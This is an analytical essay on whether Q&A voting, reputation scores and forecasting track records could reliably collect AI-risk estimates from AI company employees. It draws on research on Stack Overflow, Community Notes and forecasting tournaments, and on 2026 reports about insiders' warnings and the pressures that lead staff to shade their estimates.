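*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) compared the security of Stack Overflow answers with whether askers had accepted them. It checked 1,429 answers containing Java code for tasks such as encryption and secure connections against a list of known weaknesses, and found that 785 were secure and 644 were insecure. Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones, so acceptance was almost useless as a sign of security.

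Votes did no better at separating secure from insecure code. Insecure answers had a higher average score, 14 against 5, but a few very popular answers can produce that kind of gap. A test based on ranks, which such answers can't distort, found no significant difference (p = 0.97), so the higher average isn't evidence that voters preferred insecure code.

Insecure answers were most common on questions about secure web connections, where they made up 355 of 505 answers. Typically, the asker's program wouldn't connect because it couldn't verify the other computer's identity, and the popular fix was to turn off the verification. Readers seem to have upvoted this answer because it got their programs running. In the largest group of near-identical insecure answers, only one of 32 warned against using the code in a real product, and askers accepted 13 of the 32.

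These readers tested whether the program in an answer ran, and votes probably tracked that quite well. They couldn't easily test whether an attacker would one day exploit it. The accuracy of a risk estimate is much more like a program's security than its ability to run, because an estimate that is too low and an insecure program both look fine until something goes wrong.

The researchers arguably judged old answers by newer standards, since some of the code used methods that experts considered acceptable at the time and only later found to be broken. That excuses the original voters, but readers kept seeing the old scores. Answers recommending MD5, a method for fingerprinting data, peaked in 2014, two years after attackers had famously exploited its weakness. An estimate of AI risk could go out of date faster, and upvotes from before a new model's release would still count.

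The other check covers a broader class of mistakes. Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018), in *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, analyzed more than 380,000 public code repositories to learn how programmers normally use functions from Java libraries. They then searched Stack Overflow for code that departed from these patterns, for instance by skipping a step that prevents crashes. They flagged 31% of 217,818 posts as possibly faulty, and accepted or upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable than the rest. The team checked 400 flagged posts by hand and found that 289 could harm a program. If that sample was typical, roughly 22% of all the posts had such a fault.

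Such faults often appear only in unusual conditions, such as when a file is missing. Someone who tries the code once under normal conditions will be satisfied and may well upvote it. This is the most worrying evidence in the voting literature for the third premise of the transfer argument, because the site is full of specialists and the questions have right answers, yet the votes still didn't reflect defects that a quick trial doesn't reveal.

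### Random order and hidden counts

The simplest fix is to shuffle the answers for each visitor. In the model above, each answer would be on top half the time, so half of all visitors would read it. The worse answer would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 votes per visitor and the better one 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The better answer would eventually win, but it could take many visitors. It would be ahead only about three times in four after 100 visitors, and about 98% of the time after 1,000. A question on a specialist site might not get 1,000 voters.

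A site can't shuffle answers forever, because readers come for the ranking. Burghardt and colleagues propose shuffling at first, with scores hidden, and sorting the answers once there are enough votes to tell which ones people prefer. Position bias then becomes useful, because it draws readers to the answers that did best during the shuffling. Dev and colleagues suggest keeping voting closed for a while after someone asks a question, so that early answers don't get a head start. This would particularly help employees who need time to check what they can disclose.

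Hiding vote counts addresses herding, so it would help against a burst of early votes by a company's friends. It would change nothing in the small model, where the damage comes entirely from who reads what. Dev and colleagues also warn that voters who can't see the usual signals may rely on different ones, such as the author's reputation outside the site. On a risk platform, the obvious substitute is the name of a famous researcher or company.

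Hiding vote counts also fails if voters have a reason to guess how others will vote. Microsoft's former service MSN QnA kept votes secret until voting closed. But Lee, Mendes Rodrigues and colleagues report in *Model for Voter Scoring and Best Answer Selection in Community Q&A Services* that it gave voters 1 point for voting and 4 points for choosing the winning answer. Someone who found a 15% estimate most convincing, but expected others to choose 3%, would have expected to earn more by voting for 3%. One user invited people to argue about Microsoft and Apple, and promised that a group of friends would also vote for the winner.

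When no voter can test a risk estimate, shuffling and hiding still give each answer a fair chance, but they can't make voters' judgments more accurate. Suppose the reassuring answer is wrong, and readers upvote it 60% of the time because it is pleasant to read, while they upvote the accurate one 50% of the time. Shuffling then ensures that the wrong answer wins. Likewise, if most voters share a mistake, fair conditions only make the votes reflect it more clearly.

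### Correcting the votes afterwards

A site that already has biased votes can try to adjust them. In the model, dividing each answer's votes by the share of visitors who read it gives the true upvote rates, which are 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5 for the worse answer and 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6 for the better one. Real sites rarely know which answers each visitor read, so researchers have to infer it.

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, use the full history of votes. They assume that the probability that a vote is positive is

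P(upvote) = σ(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D))

Here q is the quality of the answer, R is the share of earlier votes that were positive, L is the answer's relative length, and D is its place on the page, with 1 for the top. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer finds the values of q, λ, ν and β that best fit the recorded votes. A large λ means voters follow earlier votes, and a large β means they favor answers near the top of the page. One can then calculate how people would have voted on each answer if all the answers had been in the same place with the same earlier votes.

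In effect, the method gives more weight to votes that were hard to get. Liu and colleagues compare two answers with three upvotes each, one always ranked first and the other always second. The second-ranked answer gets a slightly higher quality estimate, 0.486 against 0.466. In another example, two answers each have three upvotes and three downvotes, but one got all its upvotes before any downvotes, while the other got them alternately. The first gets the lower estimate, −0.146 against −0.118, because its early upvotes may have been herding and its later downvotes went against the crowd.

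In tests on 120 Stack Exchange communities, the method ranked answers better than both raw votes and an earlier correction method in 74% to 78% of communities, depending on the measure of success. The improved ranking could still be weak. In the Politics community, its correlation with the standard of quality rose from 0.08 to only 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. That standard was a helpfulness rating by GPT-4o, an AI model from 2024, and the alternative was how positive the comments on an answer were. Neither establishes that an answer is correct. The method also assumes that relative length is the only feature of an answer that affects both its earlier votes and its next vote, which is unlikely to be quite true.

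Voters on the mathematics sites tended to follow the majority but were less influenced by an answer's position on the page. Voters on Politics and Philosophy followed the majority little but strongly favored answers near the top. Questions about AI risk resemble politics and philosophy more than mathematics, so designers of a risk platform should probably focus on its layout first.

When nobody can test an estimate, the weak point is q, the formula's term for quality, because it measures only the voter approval that remains after the correction. If voters all overlook the same flaw, q does not reflect it. The insecure code would have done well even after a perfect correction, because it would also have removed the error message for readers who found it at the bottom of the page.

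Some corrections make this problem worse. To defend MSN QnA against random and coordinated voting, Lee and colleagues gave more weight to the votes of people who often agree with other voters. Suppose nine people vote on one question, six for answer A and three for answer B. Under the basic version of the rule, each person who chose A gets twice the weight of each person who chose B, so A's lead grows from 2:1 to 4:1. The researchers openly assume that no standard of correctness exists outside the community, which is reasonable for riddles and debates about computers. But whether an AI disaster happens is a matter of fact, and an employee who keeps disagreeing with the majority may be the one who has seen the test results.

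### Separate votes for agreement and value

An upvote can mean "this is right" or "I'm glad somebody wrote this", and on a disputed topic a reader may hold only one of these views. Since 2022, LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post, has let readers vote on comments in two ways. One vote records how much they value the comment and affects its place on the page. The other records whether they agree with it and doesn't affect the comment's place or the author's points. A well-argued comment that most readers disagree with can therefore appear prominently, with a high value score and a negative agreement score.

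This suits a risk platform. An employee's unpopular but well-reasoned estimate would stay visible, and readers could still see that it is unpopular. If most voters are wrong, the second vote at least keeps their error from deciding the ranking. How well this works depends on whether people keep the two votes separate when they feel strongly, and it seems no published experiment has tested that.

Agreement votes are a poor way to collect probability estimates, however. If the five employees from earlier voted on an answer of 10%, the one who said 1% and the one who said 40% would both click "disagree", for opposite reasons. A total of −2 might mean that most readers find the estimate far too high, that most find it far too low, or that they are split. A platform would learn more by asking every voter for their own probability, but it would then have to combine the estimates.

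### Agreement across opposed camps

In Community Notes, a program on the social network X, users write short notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X publishes a note when people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful, because a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide.

Wojcik and colleagues (2022) set out the method in *Birdwatch*, named after the program's original title. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

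r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

The first term, μ, is the average of all ratings, and iᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate. The product fᵤ · fₙ represents taste, and is positive when the user's viewpoint matches the note's slant and negative when they clash. The computer infers these viewpoints from who rates which notes alike, without labels for which camp each user belongs to. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness beyond what generosity and taste explain. In the basic version, X shows a note if iₙ reaches about 0.40.

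Suppose that ratings run from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful), that the average is 0.3, and that all users are equally generous. One camp has 80 raters with a viewpoint of +1, and the other has 20 with a viewpoint of −1. Everyone in the large camp likes note A and everyone in the small camp dislikes it, while 70% of each camp like note B. A simple count would rank A first, with 80% approval against 70%. In the model, A has a slant of 0.5 and an iₙ of 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the large camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the small one. B has no slant and an iₙ of 0.4, so X would show B and not A. The real calculation also penalizes large values of iₙ, so it attributes approval to raters' viewpoints where possible.

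The published notes seem to be accurate, at least on some topics. In *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, Allen and colleagues (2024) sampled 205 notes and judged about 97% entirely accurate. The tradeoff is that X had left more than 90% of proposed notes unpublished, as the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025. Some of those were presumably bad, but others were probably accurate notes on subjects where the camps couldn't agree.

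AI risk also has recognizable camps, and raters might include both people who fear catastrophe and people who think the fear is overblown. Both might find it helpful to learn that a company postponed a safety test, if the employee who reports it can provide evidence. The method has done well on statements of this kind, since raters can look at a source. A 10% estimate of the chance of human extinction has no such source. The method would probably give it a low score for being divisive, whether or not it was accurate, and might rank a vague compromise that neither camp minds above it.

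Agreement across camps is good evidence when the camps make different mistakes, because a view they share is then unlikely to be wrong, but it offers no protection against a mistake they all make. Programmers who disagreed about almost everything else could all see that the insecure code had fixed the connection. Likewise, optimists and pessimists about AI may read the same public test results and be equally unaware of what a company left out. The algorithm would score the few employees who know as if they simply had unusual taste.

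## Reputation scores and track records

The fourth premise of the transfer argument is that users' standing on the platform comes to reflect their accuracy. On an ordinary site, standing means the reputation score, which is mostly the sum of votes on a user's posts. Adding up votes evens out luck, but not a bias that most voters share. If voters prefer reassuring answers, a user who always reassures them will build up a high score.

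### What the points reward

A user's reputation score depends heavily on how many answers they write. At Stack Overflow's rate of 10 points per upvote, a user who writes 200 answers with two upvotes each earns 4,000 points, while one who writes ten answers with 20 upvotes each earns 2,000. In *Mining Stack Exchange*, Posnett, Warburg and colleagues therefore treat reputation as a measure of quantity and a person's average score per answer as the measure of quality.

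A single popular post can also supply much of a user's reputation. In *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, Wang, German and colleagues studied 93,053 users with at least 1,000 points. For the median user, one answer supplied 12% of all points, and 35% of answers earned nothing. About 14% of the users had earned most of their points by asking questions. One of them had 38,202 points, 89% of which came from a single question. The score is a better indicator of expertise among the highest-scoring users, who earn a larger share of their points from answers.

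Wang and colleagues suggest a "v-index", under which a user scores v for having written v answers with at least v upvotes each. The user with 200 modest answers would score 2, and the user with ten popular ones would score 10. The index corrects for volume and for lucky hits, but it still measures approval.

*Building reputation in StackOverflow* (2013) found that users can gain points quickly by answering promptly or first, at off-peak hours, on topics with few experts, and in many different areas. *Understanding the factors for fast answers* criticizes the rules for awarding no points for speed. Fast answers still earn more points, because early answers get a head start.

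Users also choose questions with points in mind. Vargo's *Analyses of User Behavior and Social Incentives in Q&A Communities* cites Tausczik and Pennebaker's study of a mathematics site, in which users who said points were unimportant still favored high-value questions as much as everyone else.

Finally, the score adds up answers on every subject, so it doesn't show expertise in any particular one, according to Singapore Management University. On a risk platform, an employee who tests models for dangerous biological knowledge and posts twice a year would rank far below a commentator who posts often on many subjects.

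### Whether high-reputation users answer better

Yahoo! Answers users with more points did give better answers, but the measured difference was small. For *Measuring the Effectiveness of Answers in Yahoo! Answers*, Chua and Banerjee posted 600 questions and collected 1,459 answers. Three trained raters, who couldn't see the answerers' scores, gave an average of 3.85 out of 5 to answers from the half of the answerers with more points and 3.73 to the rest. Given how widely the ratings varied, and assuming they roughly follow a bell curve, a random answer from the first group would beat a random one from the second only about 54% of the time. The high scorers also wrote longer and less readable answers. But the dividing line was only 2,075 points, on a site where some users had hundreds of thousands, so the study provides little evidence about the users with the highest scores.

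Reputation was a better guide in mathematics. Tausczik and Pennebaker found that a person's score on the site and their reputation as a mathematician outside it both predicted how good others thought their contributions were. Vargo reports that the site's score was a slightly better predictor for answers. Mathematicians can check one another's arguments, which probably helps.

Posnett and colleagues found that good answerers can be identified from their first few answers. On Server Fault, a site for system administrators, they took people with more than ten answers and ranked them by the average score of their first five. The top 5% kept getting higher scores than the others, although they slipped somewhat toward the average. Experience made no visible difference, as people's scores in the first and second halves of their time on the site were nearly identical. Good answerers seem to have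 been good when they joined, rather than learning on the site. If the same is true of risk estimates, taking part in a platform won't by itself reliably make users more accurate. The scores are votes, however, so what persisted may partly have been skill at pleasing voters.

*Knowledge Sharing and Yahoo Answers* (Adamic, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) tested whether users who focus on fewer categories have a larger share of their answers chosen as best. It covered 41,266 users who had each posted at least 40 answers in a month, and measured how scattered their answers were with entropy, which is zero when all of a user's answers are in one category and rises as they spread out. Across the whole site, entropy had almost no correlation with the share of best answers (−0.02). The correlation was −0.22 within computing and science, where focused users did somewhat better, −0.13 for family and relationships,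 and −0.01 for sports.

Adamic and colleagues suggest that people choose best answers for different reasons in different categories. In a discussion, the asker may choose the answer that agrees with them. If people discuss AI catastrophe the way they discuss sports, specialists would gain little standing from knowing more.

Readers may not pay much attention to reputation. For *Perceptions of Answer Quality in an Online Technical Question and Answer Forum*, Hart and Sarma showed 34 people who had passed a short programming test pairs of correct answers with invented reputation scores of around 140,000 or 20,000 points. The scores had no detectable effect on how people rated the answers, and only one participant mentioned them. The study was small, and even the lower score was high. But if the result holds, a score that tracked accuracy would help readers mainly by changing which answers the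 site shows them.

### Badges and cheating

Many sites also award badges, most of them for the amount of activity. Stack Overflow's Electorate badge, for example, requires 600 votes on questions. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues lined up users' activity by the day they won this badge. Voting on questions rose substantially before that day, then fell almost immediately to near its old level. Voting on answers, which didn't count toward the 600, dropped as users got close to the badge.

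Part of that rise may be a statistical illusion. Someone who ignores badges and votes only on every tenth day, 30 times each, can only reach 600 votes on a voting day. A graph centered on the day they earn the badge therefore shows a spike of 30 votes, though they average three a day. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, accounted for this in data on 6,916 winners of the same badge. About 20% of them sharply increased their activity to get it, and more than 40% didn't respond at all. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) likewise found that the effect depends on the type of user. A badge for making 100 risk estimates would therefore get more estimates from a minority of users, but it wouldn't make those estimates more careful.

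Some Stack Overflow users manipulate reputation scores. For *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021), Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues read 1,697 posts from forums where users discuss how the site is run, and identified six kinds of fraud. These include voting rings, in which friends upvote one another's posts; bounty fraud, in which someone offers points for the best answer and gives them to a friend; and revenge voting, in which users downvote a person who has criticized them. Voting rings came up most often, but the researchers had found the posts by searching for "voting ring", so this doesn't show that rings are the most common fraud.

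The team then wrote programs to flag isolated groups whose members mostly answer one another's questions, and users whose scores jump suddenly. Stack Overflow had already taken points away from roughly 60% to 80% of the flagged users, but it had often penalized only one or two members of a suspicious group. Such groups may have become easier to form since then, because Stack Overflow announced in November 2025 that it was opening voting to everyone. Users had previously needed 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote.

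Voting rings would be harder to detect on a platform for AI company staff. The few people who can judge an answer about a particular safety test probably work together and would upvote one another's answers. A program that looks for closed groups might not be able to tell an honest safety team from a ring organized by the company's press office.

### A record of scored forecasts

Forecasting sites instead base reputation on accuracy. On Metaculus, users give probabilities for resolvable questions, and the site scores each forecast once the answer is known. Other users' approval doesn't affect the score, so an employee whose estimates everyone disliked could still have the best record.

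The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested whether such records reflect skill. From 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers forecast world events in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The project ranked them by Brier score and each year named the top 2% "superforecasters". According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year, and the year-to-year correlation in results across all forecasters was about 0.65. Luck alone would give a correlation of zero. The project put superforecasters in teams together, which probably helped them stay in the top 2%, but much of the difference between forecasters was evidently due to skill.

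Fame is a poor substitute for a track record. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The better-known experts tended to be less accurate and more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock suggests this is because the media like experts who apply one big idea to everything and tell a simple, confident story, while better forecasters draw on many ideas and qualify their claims.

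*Who is Authoritative?* (Paul, Hong and Chi, 2012) concluded from Quora data and ten interviews that voting on the site tends to favor people who are already popular, and can promote answers that aren't the best. On a platform for risk estimates, someone who had gained a large following with a dramatic estimate, high or low, would start with an advantage that has little to do with accuracy.

### Why well-informed people shade their estimates

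Readers can give credit to the wrong people, and the wish for credit can also change what people say. One of the Quora users whom Paul and colleagues interviewed, an entrepreneur, made a special effort when he wanted to impress the asker. That may only lead to better answers, but economists have shown that advisers who care how they look often move their advice away from what they believe toward something safer or more rewarding to say. This can happen even when they know a lot and have no stake in the decision.

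Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) explains why a manager might copy a colleague. Their idea works equally well for two employees, Ana and Ben, who say in turn whether a new model is dangerous. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being well informed. Well-informed people have all seen the same evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time. The others are in effect tossing coins, and nobody knows which kind they are. Ana says "safe". Ben's own evidence says "dangerous", so he now thinks the two equally likely. If readers assume that both are speaking honestly, they will later put the chance that Ben is well informed at:

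| | Ben turns out right | Ben turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agreed with Ana | 65% | 46% |
| Ben contradicted Ana | 53% | 13% |

Agreeing is better for Ben's reputation either way. Two well-informed people always agree in this example, so a disagreement suggests that at least one of them is guessing, while a shared mistake looks like bad luck. Ben therefore says "safe", and readers hear two reassuring opinions based only on Ana's evidence. If readers realize that he would have copied her anyway, they learn nothing from his agreement and still see a 50% chance that he is well informed. If he contradicted her, that chance would fall to 33% on average. The example assumes that well-informed people share the same evidence, which is fairly realistic inside one company, where colleagues read the same test results.

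People may also shade their estimates toward what the public already believes, even with no colleague to copy. Ottaviani and Sørensen analyze this in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). As a simple illustration, suppose public evidence puts the chance that a model has some dangerous capability at 10%. Half of all employees are good judges, who read their private evidence correctly 90% of the time, and half are poor judges, who do so 50% of the time. Nobody knows which kind they are. Carla reads her evidence as showing that the model has the capability. Across both kinds of judge, such readings are right 70% of the time on average, so her probability should rise from 10% to about 21%.

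If she has to answer yes or no, readers who later learn the truth will put the chance that she is a good judge at 64% if she was right and 17% if she was wrong. "No" is still more likely to be right, so she can expect readers to put that chance at 54% on average if she says "no", against 26% if she says "yes". She says "no", and the public never learns that there was evidence of danger. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasters can state a number, but they are tempted to move it toward the public's estimate. Once readers allow for this, forecasters can no longer convey exactly what they know.

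When only the top forecaster in a contest wins a prize, someone who gives the same estimate as everyone else can at best share the prize. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that this leads forecasters to exaggerate their differences from the consensus. A risk platform with a prominent leaderboard might therefore get bolder estimates that are no more honest.

The adviser in Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) fears seeming biased rather than ignorant. Suppose 30% of employees call every model safe to protect the company, and the other 70% are honest and find reassuring evidence half the time. If the honest employees always report what they find, 65% of all reports are "safe", and 46% of those come from biased employees, while none of the "dangerous" reports do. An honest employee who wants people to listen next time is then tempted to say "dangerous" even when the evidence is reassuring.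 If readers mainly suspect employees of exaggerating the danger, as some suspected Hubinger of fear marketing, honest employees are tempted to play it down.

In Morris's model, if advisers care enough about their future influence, their advice conveys no information. Readers who only know that staff care about their reputations can't tell whether to adjust an estimate up or down, because that depends on how each employee fears being seen. The models also leave out workplace pressures, which could add to the distortion.

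A record based on Brier scores removes some of these temptations. If Carla believes the probability is 21%, she expects a score of about 0.17 if she says so and a worse score of 0.21 if she says 0%. Copying a colleague or trying to avoid the appearance of bias would also make her less accurate. But this only works if readers judge her by her record and it contains enough forecasts to judge.

### What a track record needs

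A forecaster needs to answer many resolvable questions to build a useful record. Suppose that events of some kind happen 20% of the time, and that one forecaster always says 20% while another always says 10%. Although the second is wrong by a factor of two, the first has the better Brier score only about 81% of the time after 50 independent questions. It takes about 200 questions to raise this to 95%.

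The questions also have to resolve quickly. An employee who answers four a month, each taking three months to resolve, has 50 results after about 16 months and 200 after more than four years. By then the employee may have changed jobs and lost the inside knowledge that made the forecasts valuable. Results are also correlated, since a model that does unexpectedly well on one test will probably do well on others. Fifty questions about the same model may provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones.

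The record must also belong to one lasting identity. Otherwise, someone can drop a bad record and try again without penalty. If a person opens ten accounts and each guesses at random on five yes-or-no questions, there is a 27% chance that at least one gets all five right. Anonymity makes these repeated attempts harder to prevent.

Questions about AI can meet these conditions to some extent. Companies release new models every few months, and questions about test scores, release dates and reported security incidents have definite answers. But questions about catastrophes may take decades to resolve, and nobody could ever earn a good score for correctly predicting human extinction.

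Such questions are also a flawed test of insiders' forecasting skill, because insiders may already know the answers. An employee who gives a 97% chance that a model will pass a test by June may have watched it pass in May. The forecast is useful to outsiders, but it shows access rather than judgment, and a long record of such forecasts would make the employee look like a brilliant forecaster. Questions about other companies' models would be a fairer test, because the employee would not have inside access to those models.

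### Whether short-term skill carries over

Short-term questions may be a useful test because some of the habits that help with them should also help with distant ones. People who update on new evidence, and who don't say 90% when they mean 60%, would presumably do better at both. The Good Judgment Project's questions covered elections, wars, treaties and markets, and the same people kept doing well, so forecasting skill isn't confined to one narrow subject. If an employee's predictions about the next model are regularly far too high, readers have good reason to doubt that person's estimate for 2035.

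However, most of those questions resolved within a year. Tetlock's earlier work found that experts' accuracy fell toward chance on questions about five years out, so they may have little long-range skill for a short-term record to reveal. Adamic and colleagues also found that a user's past best answers in a category helped predict whether the asker would choose their new answer there as best, but best answers in other categories added nothing to that prediction. This is only weak evidence about forecasting, because it concerns askers' choices.

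Few short-term questions test whether someone can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, although the difference is enormous for a catastrophe. If such events happen 3% of the time, someone who says 3% needs to answer about 900 questions to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than someone who says 1%. No employee will answer 900 independent questions about rare AI disasters. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record of forecasting test scores and still be wrong about the risk of extinction by a factor of three or even thirty.

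A short-term track record is probably most useful for judging the early steps of an argument. In the earlier three-step estimate of a major AI-assisted cyberattack, an employee's good record of predicting what new models can do is a fairly strong reason to trust their figure for whether models become capable enough. It is a weaker reason to trust their figure for whether attackers get past the safeguards, and very little reason to trust their figure for whether the attack would succeed, which depends on how attackers and defenders behave outside the company.

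## What AI company staff gain or lose by speaking frankly

A track record helps readers only if employees enter the probabilities they actually believe. The second premise of the transfer argument is that they will do so and will say frankly what they know. The models of reputation described earlier give general reasons to doubt this. AI company staff also have their shares, colleagues and confidential information to think about, and since November 2026 Anthropic's staff have had public shareholders to think about too.

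### The September 2026 resignation

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, he posted that executives choose careful words for reporters to seem reasonable, yet "express fear privately" (quoted in *I Agree With Jacob*, a 2026 post on the personal blog of a programmer, paddo). If he is right, executives understate their fears to reporters. But Coxon is one witness, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic after working at OpenAI.

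Several people still employed at the companies then supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10% for human extinction within a decade in a reply to him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, as writing in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

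The worry extended beyond Anthropic. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure.

These statements are fairly good evidence that many insiders are afraid, but weaker evidence that insiders hide their fear, since all of these people expressed it in public.

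### Pressures in both directions

Most of the pressures on employees can push their risk estimates either up or down.

| Pressure | When it lowers estimates | When it raises them |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Alarm puts off investors or brings regulation | Danger makes the technology look powerful and valuable |
| Confidentiality | The employee can't mention bad test results | The employee can't mention reassuring ones |
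| Promises not to criticize the employer | A high estimate sounds like criticism | Rarely |
| Standing with colleagues | The team admires people who build models | The team expects everyone to be worried |
| Company messaging | Leaders dismiss the risk | Leaders warn about it |
| A stock-market listing | Lawyers want staff to say nothing new | The company has already warned investors |
| Belief in the mission | The question is about the employee's own company | The question is about AI in general |
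| Public attention | The employee wants to avoid a storm | The employee wants an audience |

It can be hard to predict whether frank warnings will raise or lower the value of staff equity. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, or become his to keep, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. When people suggested that talk of extinction was good for the share price, he replied that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". According to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, the warning from inside the company could instead complicate its listing. Coxon also still held shares in OpenAI, so even his own financial interest is unclear.

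Employees who speak frankly probably risk more money by endangering their jobs than by lowering the share price. Suppose an employee owns $2 million of shares and writes a post that lowers the company's value by 0.1%. If the company is worth $1 trillion, shareholders together lose $1 billion, but the employee loses only $2,000. If the same employee has another $1 million of unvested shares and sees a 5% chance that the post leads to dismissal, the expected loss is $50,000, which can discourage frankness even if the employer never threatens anyone.

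Anthropic listed its shares in November. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion. Its prospectus, the document that describes an offering to investors, warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This gives staff some cover, because an employee who says that AI could kill everyone is repeating a risk the company has already disclosed. But the prospectus doesn't give a probability, so an employee who puts the risk at 30% is telling investors something new, and the company's lawyers might well prefer the vaguer warning.

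Companies also influence estimates through what their leaders say. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, called a real loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes both, along with a skeptical reply from Alex Bores, a New York legislator. Bores wrote that tech companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Outsiders learn more from a company's support for a rule that would bind it than from an alarming statement that requires no sacrifice.

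In *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), the columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, lists reasons to distrust warnings from AI companies. Critics can reasonably suspect that the warnings are marketing, blame-shifting, or an attempt to get rules written in the companies' favor. All three motives would push public estimates of risk up.

Colleagues can push an employee's stated risk estimate down. In videos collected by the nonprofit Palisade Research, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Someone who wants a promotion on a model-building team would then have reason to sound relaxed about risk. On a safety team, employees may have reason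 to sound worried, because saying that extinction is very unlikely implies that their colleagues' work matters less than those colleagues think.

Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. People who believe in this mission can comfortably give a high probability that AI causes a disaster, since that risk is why their company exists, but they would be much less comfortable giving a high probability that their own company causes it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. A risk platform should therefore ask employees separately about AI in general and about their own employer, and compare the answers.

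Alarming statements can attract a lot of attention, but not reliably. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centers in the meantime, and notes that an audience can grow as rapidly for a true warning as for a false one. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, says that "fear sells". An employee who wants to be famous can't count on a warning to achieve that, but is even less likely to become famous for a risk estimate of 0.5%.

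Unlike the other pressures, confidentiality can keep an employee from changing a published estimate. Suppose an employee has publicly put the risk at 5% for years and then sees an internal test go very badly. Raising the estimate to 30% the next morning would reveal to attentive readers that something had happened. A cautious employee would leave the old figure in place, and the platform would keep displaying an estimate its author no longer believes. The same would happen after unexpectedly good news. This is especially harmful on a forecasting site, because employees stop updating when they know the most.

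Staff probably have a growing amount to keep quiet about. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios reported in November, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. It is unclear how many of these people would have said so on a public site under their own names.

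### What shading does to an average

A simple model shows how much damage one of these pressures can do. Suppose an employee believes that the probability of some harm is p, but would rather not stray far from a safe figure m. The employee reports r, chosen to make this cost as small as possible:

cost = (r − p)² + λ(r − m)²

The first part is the cost of misstating one's belief. It is also the amount by which the employee expects the misstatement to worsen their Brier score on the question. The second part is the cost of standing apart from the safe figure, and λ is how much the employee cares about that compared with accuracy. The cost is lowest where its slope, 2(r − p) + 2λ(r − m), is zero. Solving for r gives

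r = (p + λm) / (1 + λ)

The estimate an employee reports is a weighted average of their belief and the safe figure, where λ is the weight on the safe figure relative to the belief. With λ = 0 the employee honestly reports their belief, and with λ = 1 the reported estimate is halfway between the two. If the employee believes 20%, the safe figure is 2% and λ is 2, the reported estimate is (20 + 2 × 2) / 3 = 8%.

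Asking more people doesn't help if they are all under the same pressure. Suppose 100 employees privately believe the risk is 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but report 8% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Someone who treated them as a random sample would calculate an average of 8% with a margin of error of about 0.7 points, although the average belief is 12 points higher. With 10,000 employees, the margin would shrink to less than a tenth of a point, but the average would still be 8%.

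Shading risk estimates downward also hides disagreement. If, under the same pressure, an employee who believes the risk is 5% reports 3%, and one who believes it is 40% reports about 15%, outsiders would see a gap of about 12 points instead of 35.

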